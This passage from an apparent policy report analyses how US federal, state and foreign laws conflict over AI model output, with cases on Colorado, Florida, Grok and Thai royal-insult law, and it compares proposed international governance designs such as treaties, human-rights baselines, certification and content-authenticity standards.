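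### Colorado's law and the federal response

The FTC's main example of a conflicting state law is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. The original 2024 act required AI companies to guard against "algorithmic discrimination" in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. The federal argument against the act would apply to any rule that makes a company change a model's output, though the act itself did not regulate what chatbots may write.

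xAI sued Colorado's attorney general on 9 April 2026, arguing that the act was unconstitutional. The US Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later and argued that the act forced developers to discriminate. On 27 April, PPC Land reports, a federal court barred the attorney general from enforcing the act, or any law amending it, until the state had finished writing its rules and the court had ruled. In May the legislature replaced the act with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The FTC maintains that the new version "poses many of the same concerns", partly because a developer might have to answer for discrimination by its customers.

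Suppose an employer in Denver asks an AI tool to rank job applicants by likely performance, and the raw ranking puts older applicants at the bottom. The developer adjusts the tool to reduce the gap between older and younger applicants. The table shows how three versions of the tool would fare if Colorado's law required the adjustment and the FTC's theory were correct.

| What the employer receives | Colorado's law | FTC's theory |
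|---|---|---|
| Raw ranking | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Adjusted ranking without a notice | Lawful | Deceptive |
| Adjusted ranking with a prominent notice | Lawful | Lawful |

The last row is Sayyed's main objection to the pre-emption claim. Because the FTC accepts disclosure as a cure, a company can obey both governments by adjusting the tool and telling its customers. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that favours free markets, also finds that companies can generally comply with both state AI laws and the FTC Act.

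Federal law can also override a state law that merely obstructs its purpose. Arnold & Porter suggest the FTC could argue that Colorado's law pushes developers into changes that are hard to explain fully to users. Sayyed answers that the burden of disclosure is not an obstacle in the legal sense, and that courts give little weight to an agency's opinion on pre-emption formed without a formal rulemaking. No court has ruled on the theory, but Sayyed's argument is stronger unless a state also forbids developers from disclosing the changes.

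Twenty-one attorneys general, including Colorado's, question whether the adjusted ranking is less accurate. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), writing for the group, argues that training data contain biases and that correcting them can improve a tool. The ACLU (2026), a civil-liberties group, gives the example of a LinkedIn algorithm whose unadjusted ranking was distorted because it favoured men for hunting for jobs more aggressively, not for being better qualified. The FTC's description would better fit an adjustment that only equalised results, whatever the applicants' qualifications.

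### Florida's case against OpenAI

A single state may try to control how a company develops its models, as Florida is doing with OpenAI. On 28 September 2026 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for a temporary injunction against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a lawsuit that accuses them of deceptive and harmful practices. According to *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* (Scribner, 2026), Uthmeier wants the court to keep minors off ChatGPT, limit its human-like features and stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved. The case was unresolved at the end of September.

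OpenAI could confine the first two changes to Florida. Its location checks might place some users near the Georgia border in the wrong state, but that would do little harm. Scribner mentions such tailoring as an option but doesn't say OpenAI has done it. State laws on chatbots already differ in other fields. Illinois, for instance, bars AI from providing mental-health treatment on its own.

Geofencing can't satisfy the third demand, because a company either trains a new model or doesn't, and it may do that work in California or Texas. If the injunction covered development outside Florida, a Florida judge would decide what OpenAI could offer in Ohio and Japan. OpenAI could object that other states have made no such demand, and Florida could reply that a dangerous model would reach its residents wherever it was trained.

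The federal government has not treated Florida's suit as it treated Colorado's law. Part of the reason may be that the suit concerns child safety, which the America First Policy Institute distinguishes from the state rules it wants to displace. The suit also relies on the same idea of consumer deception as the FTC. But a federal policy against a patchwork of state rules is hard to reconcile with one state controlling the development of new models, whatever the state's motive.

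### Foreign rules and American users

The FTC's proposal targets state laws, but its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had applied similar reasoning to foreign laws a year earlier. On 21 August 2025 he wrote to more than a dozen technology companies, including Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and X. The FTC's list of recipients does not include OpenAI or Anthropic. Ferguson complained about the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act, and warned that foreign governments might be counting on companies to prefer uniform policies. A company could find it simpler to apply a European restriction to Americans as well, even when European law did not require it.

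His letter, which the FTC published, gives two legal grounds for action. Censoring Americans "to appease a foreign power" may be deceptive because consumers do not expect such censorship, especially if the company does not prominently disclose the reason. Applying one country's rules to consumers outside that country may also be unfair. *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms* (Ridgway, Simon et al., 2025) reads the letter as a warning to companies that extend policies written for the DSA to US users.

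Neither document applies this reasoning to an AI model altered to meet a foreign law, but doing so takes only a small inference. If hiding the influence of Colorado's law deceives users, hiding the influence of Thailand's should too, and Americans presumably expect Thai law's influence even less. The strength of the FTC's case would depend on the content, the company's intent and what users were told.

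Refusing to make child abuse images would raise no problem, whichever country's law prompted the refusal, because the First Amendment does not protect such images. A flyer against the Thai king is protected political speech, so the theory would closely fit a provider that deliberately trained its model to refuse such flyers everywhere because of Thai law, without telling Americans. The refusals that the Oversight Board found are weaker evidence, since the Board could not establish their cause. If they were an accident of training, they would be more like a technical limit than the deliberate steering that the FTC targets.

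Chinese services are the clearest case. If a Chinese provider advertises its assistant in the United States as helpful and accurate, the FTC could argue that it should disclose the political restrictions Chinese law requires. The FTC might struggle to collect a penalty from a company without American assets, but it could more easily act against American businesses that build on Chinese models. Arnold & Porter warns that companies adapting another developer's model could face enforcement even though they can't control many of its features.

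FDD wants the FTC to go further and require a label on answers that rely heavily on an adversary's state media. A provider could do this when a chatbot retrieves articles while answering, since the provider knows which sites the chatbot used. Labeling would be much harder when the influence comes from training data, because most of the state-scripted text that Waight and colleagues found came from outside known government and news sites, and there is no record of which documents shaped a sentence.

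The Dutch order against Grok could produce a clash because it protects residents of the Netherlands wherever the user is. Suppose a man in Texas asks Grok for a picture of a woman who lives in Utrecht, showing her in an opaque bikini. If Grok complied, a Dutch court could penalise xAI. If Grok refused, the FTC could object that a foreign court's rule was restricting an American, because the First Amendment may protect such a picture.

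xAI could refuse and tell the user that a Dutch court order was the reason. That would answer the charge of deception, in the same way as a notice about Colorado's law. OpenAI has already promised notices of this kind when the law makes ChatGPT leave something out. Disclosure does not automatically answer the charge of unfairness, though. For that, the FTC must show a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. A user who knows about the restriction can try another image generator, and the woman in Utrecht benefits from the refusal, so the charge would probably fail. The FTC would also have to explain why a company may not adopt a stricter rule of its own accord, since the First Amendment protects that choice.

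### Visa bans and the European replies

The US government has also acted against people it holds responsible for foreign speech rules. In December 2025 the State Department imposed visa restrictions on Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had overseen the DSA, and on four leaders of groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. One of them, Imran Ahmed, leads the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which a month later estimated how many sexualised images Grok had made. He lives in the United States, and a federal judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him.

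Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the five "agents of the global censorship-industrial complex" and accused European ideologues of pressing American platforms to punish American opinions. David Kaye, a law professor and former UN expert on freedom of expression, replied that there was no censorship or viewpoint discrimination. In *The Trump Lie About Europe and Why it Matters* (2026), Kaye traces the European rules to a decade when far-right parties and Russian proxies used social media to stir up hatred of migrants and minorities.

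Both men overstate their case. The DSA makes platforms deal with content that other European laws forbid, though it does not itself define which posts are illegal. Some of that content, such as Holocaust denial, is legal in the United States, so by American standards this is censorship. That alone does not prove Rubio's charge, which concerns what Europe does to Americans. Rulings by the EU's highest court support him only in part. The court declined to make Google remove links outside the Union, but it let national courts order Facebook to remove posts worldwide.

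The European Commission strongly condemned the restrictions. It insisted on the EU's sovereign right to regulate its own market and promised to respond quickly to defend it if necessary. President Emmanuel Macron of France called the measures intimidation and coercion. The British government responded more mildly. It acknowledged that every country may set its own visa rules, but said it supported the laws and institutions that keep the most harmful content off the internet.

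Visa bans place no duty on an AI provider, and the DSA remained in force. The bans may still affect how keenly officials and researchers pursue American companies. In October 2026, critics accused the EU's diplomatic service of giving in to American pressure over a conference on disinformation, according to Euronews' *EU diplomatic arm under fire for bowing to US over disinformation* (2026). But the Commission opened its case over Grok a month after the bans.

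### What a provider can do

A provider facing incompatible demands from two governments can obey each one on its own territory, follow the stricter rule everywhere, leave one of the markets or go to court, and companies have tried all four.

| Choice | Example | Outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply locally | X hid some of Grok's posts from users in Turkey in July 2025 | The posts stayed visible elsewhere | Fails when a law follows the victim or the product across borders |
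| Comply everywhere | Anthropic watermarked Claude's text worldwide because of an EU rule | One version for all customers | Extends one country's rule to people who never voted for it |
| Withdraw | OpenAI disabled ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 | It returned about four weeks later, with new privacy information and controls | Users lose every lawful function too |
| Litigate | xAI sued Colorado in April 2026 | A court suspended enforcement after 18 days, and the state replaced the law | Depends on a court that can overrule the government concerned |

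Applying a country's rules only to users in that country best fits what the FTC has asked for, because Ferguson objected to foreign rules that affect consumers elsewhere, which a Thai filter for users in Thailand does not do. An American tourist in Bangkok is a harder case, because parts of the letter refer to Americans and others to people outside the foreign jurisdiction. But it would be odd if the FTC expected a provider to break Thai law in Thailand for anyone with a US passport, and the provider would not normally know who has one.

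Applying a foreign rule worldwide creates a new risk in the United States if the rule removes lawful speech. Anthropic's watermark is safer because Anthropic announced it and it removes nothing from an answer. A worldwide refusal to mock foreign leaders would be much riskier, particularly if the provider didn't disclose the reason. For a small company that can't afford to maintain separate versions for different countries, a clear public explanation is probably the cheapest protection.

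Withdrawing a service from a country puts pressure on both the provider and the government. The Italian regulator lost nothing directly when ChatGPT went offline, but Italians lost a popular service, and OpenAI had an obvious reason to negotiate. A threat to withdraw is less convincing when the provider depends on that market. Leaving the Netherlands also would not free xAI from the Dutch order, because users in other countries could still generate undressed images of Dutch residents.

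Litigation has worked best for American companies against American states, where the constitution gives them strong arguments. xAI won a block on Minnesota's nudification law, but it did not succeed in Amsterdam, where the court could not apply the First Amendment to Dutch and European law. An American company can ask a court at home to refuse to enforce a foreign order, as Yahoo did, but Yahoo's case ended after five years without settling whether the order could be enforced. Even a victory would protect only the company's American assets. A European court can still reach other property if the company has an office in Dublin or customers who pay in euros.

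## What international rules have been proposed?

Providers can only react when two governments make conflicting demands, but governments could prevent some of these conflicts by agreeing on rules beforehand. They could all ban the same minimum set of content, hold companies to a human-rights standard, put models under national control, certify one another's regulation, or share technical standards. Some of these approaches exist in treaties and others only in policy papers, and few were designed to address disputed speech.

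Three cases help to test the proposed rules. A man in Chile posts a realistic AI-made nude of a woman in Portugal. A woman in Australia has a chatbot write a limerick mocking the Thai king and posts it where people in Thailand can read it. A man in California posts a realistic, unlabelled video satirising a German minister, and it spreads in Germany.

### A common minimum

International rules could start with what most countries already ban, above all sexual images of children and of adults who did not consent. The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime partly does this. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. Countries that join must make certain acts crimes and help one another collect electronic evidence. Lexaris' *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists Article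 14 on child sexual abuse material and Article 16 on spreading intimate images without consent.

Even on child abuse, where all the delegates shared the aim, Digital Watch reports that they argued over whether the offence should cover only acts committed "without right". Switzerland and others said national authorities needed the phrase to act against criminal material, while countries such as Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo opposed it. The final text, attached to the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), keeps the phrase. It also lets each state limit Article 14 to material showing an existing person, so Japan could join and keep its exception for drawings.

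Article 16 has a larger gap. It covers sharing an intimate image but not making one, and it defines such an image as a visual recording of something that was private at the time. The nude of the Portuguese woman may fall outside that definition because it doesn't record a real event. A prosecutor could point to the words "made by any means" in the definition, but a court might still decide that the article covers only real images. States can go further in their own laws, as England and South Korea have.

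The Dutch Treaty Database's *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit* lists 81 signatories up to the end of July 2026, and its *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* adds 14 more by late September, including India and Indonesia. Japan, South Korea and the United States are not among them. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime reported that the United States had not ruled out signing later, and expected the treaty to reach the 40 ratifications it needs soon. Almost a year after the Hanoi signing ceremony, the treaty had three ratifications, from Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam. Chile and Portugal have signed but not ratified.

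Qatar ratified with a reservation that it is not bound by Articles 14, 15 (on grooming) and 16, on the grounds that they contradict Islamic law, its legislation and its social and cultural values. This does not mean that Qatar permits such images. It may object to making consent the test, since a state that bans all sexual images does not need a consent test. But the reservation shows that a country can join the treaty and opt out of the part that seemed easiest to agree on. All three states also rejected the clause that would let another member take them to the International Court of Justice.

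The older Budapest Convention on Cybercrime is much more widely adopted, with 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). The United States and Japan belong to it. It covers sexual images of children but has no offence for intimate images of adults.

The Council of Europe also has a treaty on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. Countries that join must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and adopt transparency rules that include identifying AI-generated content. The treaty does not ban any particular image or statement, and each country may choose how to apply the treaty's duties to private companies. None of these treaties would settle the case of the limerick or the satirical video, because the countries' laws differ on them.

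### A human-rights baseline

Another approach sets a standard for how companies respond to national laws, without changing the laws themselves. Under Principle 23 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should obey applicable law and respect human rights wherever they operate, look for ways to honour human rights when the two conflict, and treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as a matter of legal compliance. According to the official commentary, a company that can't fully comply with both the law and human rights is expected to respect human rights as far as circumstances allow and to be able to show its efforts.

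The Global Network Initiative (GNI), in which technology companies work with rights groups, academics and investors, has a more detailed procedure. Member companies commit to asking governments for written demands that cite a legal basis, and to interpreting both the demands and the government's jurisdiction narrowly. They may also challenge a demand in court. If Thailand ordered a member to suppress the limerick, the company would ask which law applied and, if it complied, hide the text only in Thailand. The Oversight Board describes this practice, called geoblocking, as a less restrictive way to comply with laws that fall short of human-rights standards, because the content stays available elsewhere.

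The Board wants AI providers to learn from this experience. It says they should publish a policy for handling government demands that conflict with human rights, and disclose how they respond to requests at every stage, from training to changes after release. Their notices to users should cover informal government pressure and their own policies as well as laws. Providers should also give business customers information about risks and restrictions in standard documents. The Board bases this on Principle 19, which it interprets as making a provider responsible for addressing harms that arise when customers build on its model.

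Much of this has precedents. Meta, Google and X publish information about government requests to remove content. In 2024, after the Board recommended it, Meta also began telling users when it had removed a post because of such a request.

A list of government requests would not reveal restrictions that no government asked for. Suzor, a Board member who helped to lead its study, accepts in *An Export We Don’t Want* that inadequate checks by companies, rather than deliberate censorship, could explain many of the refusals the Board found. Providers would have to test their models country by country, as the Board did, to find such refusals. A new project by the UN human rights office and BSR, an organisation that advises companies, aims to build human-rights checks into the design of AI products, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026).

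The baseline is clearest on the Thai king, because a company can treat the insult law as incompatible with human rights and limit the law's reach. It is less clear on the German minister, because human-rights law protects satire but also lets states protect reputations. A German court could therefore restrict a video that looks genuine without necessarily violating anyone's rights.

Enforcement is the main weakness of the proposed rules. The Guiding Principles don't bind companies, and a government can make it a crime to disclose its demands. A provider with a large business in that country may keep quiet.

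### National control

A government can also seek control over the model itself. It can support a sovereign model, which a domestic organisation trains and runs, or license a local version from a foreign provider, as Estonia has done for its schools. The state can influence a sovereign model's training data as well as its filters, but the provider of a licensed version can refuse a change or leave the country. OpenAI, for instance, says its red lines apply in every country.

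Few countries could train a leading model. American institutions produced 59 of the notable AI models of 2025, China produced 35 and all other countries produced 13, according to a Costa Rican co-chair's speech in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. The United States and China thus produced 88% of the total, and they also held about 90% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. Adapting an open-weight model is far cheaper, but the adapted model may keep restrictions from its country of origin, as models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did.

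A local version could also handle the local language better. The same speaker noted that models are often less safe in languages with little digital text. A developer who knows Thai well could catch abuse that a filter built for English would miss, but the government could use the same skill to catch veiled jokes about the king.

National control determines which law the local model follows, but it doesn't stop people from using foreign models. A Thai model might refuse to write the limerick, but the woman in Australia has no reason to use it. People in Thailand can also use foreign models unless the government blocks them, as China does. The design therefore restricts speech effectively only when a country combines it with a national firewall. It doesn't protect the woman in Portugal, because her abuser can use any model available in Chile.

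### Certification backed by trade limits

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a stronger form of enforcement. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries based on whether they had adopted the standards and could enforce them. National regulators would normally license and inspect companies.

Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. States usually have to act together to punish a violator. If a country had to adopt these trade limits to get its own certificate, punishment would be the default, and states would have to act together to prevent it.

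The proposal borrows from civil aviation, where the United States can bar a country's airlines if that country's government fails to meet international safety standards. Trager and colleagues note that aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year the standards body began, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of this improvement. The other example is the international body that fights money laundering. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but Trager and colleagues concede that its effect on money laundering itself is hard to assess.

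They focus on threats to public safety, where they think states share many values. They would extend the scheme to other matters only where states agree, because societal values differ and they think national policies should express them. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major countries could set up the agreement and let the trade limits attract others.

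Aviation standards work because every country wants planes to land safely and inspectors can agree on whether one has crashed. Countries lack that agreement on disputed speech, and Thailand and Australia disagree on whether the limerick is harmful at all. If the standard followed Thai law, Australian software could lose foreign markets because Australia allows jokes about a king. If it followed Australian law, Thailand would have to change its criminal code to export a translation app. A standard that avoided the subject would not resolve the conflict.

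International trade law might not keep such disputes out. Trager and colleagues argue that it allows restrictions needed to protect safety, life or health, as long as these are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. Trade law also has an exception for public morals, which a government could invoke against speech. China invoked it to defend its limits on who could import foreign books and films, but lost in 2009 because the World Trade Organization's judges did not accept that the limits were necessary.

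Sexual deepfakes suit certification better. Inspectors could check whether a country bans them and whether its regulator tests providers' safeguards, for example by counting how many of a fixed set of requests succeed. But a free nudification website has no goods for customs officers to stop. Other countries would have to block it, which they can already do without a certificate.

### Shared technical standards

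Countries can agree on how to describe content even when they disagree about which content to allow. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a UN declaration that would set expectations for content authenticity, election safeguards and platforms' duties.

C2PA credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin, already offer a common format. If the Californian's video carried one, a platform could show a prominent label in India, a different one in Germany and perhaps none in the United States, even if the three countries disagreed about satire. This works only while the credential stays attached to the file.

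A credential could also endanger the person who made the content. If it contained an identifier linked to a user's account, police could trace a cartoon of the Thai king to the person who requested it. Five civil-society coalitions want systems such as C2PA to put privacy before surveillance and to have independent verification, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026).

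Providers could also use a common format to report legal restrictions. The web has had one since 2016. A site that blocks a page for legal reasons can return the error code 451, and the standard recommends explaining who made the demand, which law it relied on and whom it affects. A chatbot could attach the same details to a refusal, and researchers could then compare providers and countries automatically. However, the code would not cover refusals that a model learned in training.

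Standards also need terms that mean the same thing everywhere. Syed Ahmed of the IT company Infosys told the UN session that his company had tried to use AI to match the requirements of different rulebooks and found it harder than expected. He said that "transparency" in an ISO standard means that a company can explain its model, while in the EU's AI Act it means that the company can provide evidence such as system logs. Definitions of "satire" and "consent" could differ in the same way.

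The table shows how each design would probably handle the three cases.

| Design | Sexual deepfake | Insult to the Thai king | Unlabelled satirical video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common minimum | Could help police in both countries, if the treaty covers AI-made images | No shared rule | No shared rule |
| Human-rights baseline | Supports a ban, to protect the woman's privacy | Any block stays within Thailand, with a notice | Protects satire, but allows some limits if the video misleads |
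| National control | No protection from models elsewhere | A Thai model refuses, but foreign ones may not | Each country sets the rule for its own model |
| Certification | Possible, because inspectors can test safeguards | Penalises one country for its speech law | Same problem as the insult |
| Shared standards | Can show that AI made the image, but not whether she consented | Can name the law behind a block, but might expose the author | Lets each country show its own label |

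### What the UN dialogue discussed

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw emerging agreement. Two are relevant to AI output, namely that human rights, and children's protection in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life, and that countries should cooperate on "inclusive and interoperable approaches". Both are too general for a provider to apply to any of the three cases.

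Participants discussed deepfakes partly as a matter of child safety. According to notes by the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026), speakers warned that developers optimise AI systems for engagement at the expense of safety, which allows deepfakes and manipulation. In their report on the dialogue, the civil-society coalitions call for zero tolerance of non-consensual intimate deepfakes. They also want a working group on content authenticity, with specific deliverables, before the next dialogue in New York in May 2027. The human-rights group WITNESS warned in *At the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that synthetic media also undermine the credibility of genuine evidence.

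Some groups began preparing for the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. An initiative that includes the Global Network Initiative (GNI) and a university centre in Delhi made submissions to the UN during and after the summit, according to GNI's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

In the session on compatibility, several speakers argued against a single set of rules. A facilitator compared AI laws to electrical plugs, which differ between countries but work with adapters, and called harmonisation "neither realistic nor entirely necessary". Costa Rica proposed starting with shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, said a comparison of the G7's code of conduct for AI developers with a framework from South-East Asia had shown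 far more common ground than gaps. He attributed many of the gaps to social or cultural differences.

Measures that make national AI rules compatible help when countries share a goal. They can reduce the cost of selling an AI system in Japan and Singapore, where both governments want it to be safe, but they cannot settle a disagreement over content, such as a limerick that Thailand wants to suppress and Australia allows.

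### National variation or common rules?

The best argument for letting each country set its own rules is that a worldwide rule on political speech would need the consent of governments that imprison people for insulting them. Such a rule could easily be stricter than Australian law, and Australian voters could not repeal it on their own. If each country keeps its own rule, a bad one does less damage abroad, at least where geofencing works.

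A supposedly neutral rule may also reflect the habits of the countries that build the models. Janowicz and colleagues cite a study which found that 45% of the images in ImageNet, a collection widely used to train AI, came from the United States and about 3% from China and India combined. Attempts to correct such imbalances can go wrong when they ignore context. For example, Google's Gemini generated pictures of Black and female Nazi soldiers after Google tried to make its output more diverse. Janowicz and colleagues also argue that an appropriate answer about Kashmir depends on both where the user comes from and where the user is now.

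Supporters of common rules can reply that a national law does not always express a nation's values. The party that won the most seats in Thailand's 2023 election had campaigned to amend the royal insult law, and the Constitutional Court dissolved it a year later because of that campaign. A provider that enforces the law out of respect for Thai values would be siding with the court against many Thai voters.

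Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, gave the Geneva session practical arguments against fragmentation. Developers can move to countries with weak oversight, and when a system causes harm, it may be unclear which law applies or who is responsible. Small companies struggle to follow many sets of rules. Countries with few experts may have to copy a powerful country's rules, even though they are formally free to write their own.

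These arguments differ in strength across the three cases. For the nude of the Portuguese woman, an international ban is easy to justify, because it restricts other people very little and a national rule can't protect her from a man in Chile. For the limerick, letting national rules vary is safer, provided that companies apply the Thai restriction only in Thailand and disclose it. For the satirical video, countries need to share only a marking format, and each can decide what its viewers see.

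States that join the cybercrime convention could act on the first case without a new treaty by declaring that they read Article 16 as covering AI-made images. Such a declaration would not bind other states, and the convention still needs 37 more ratifications to take effect.
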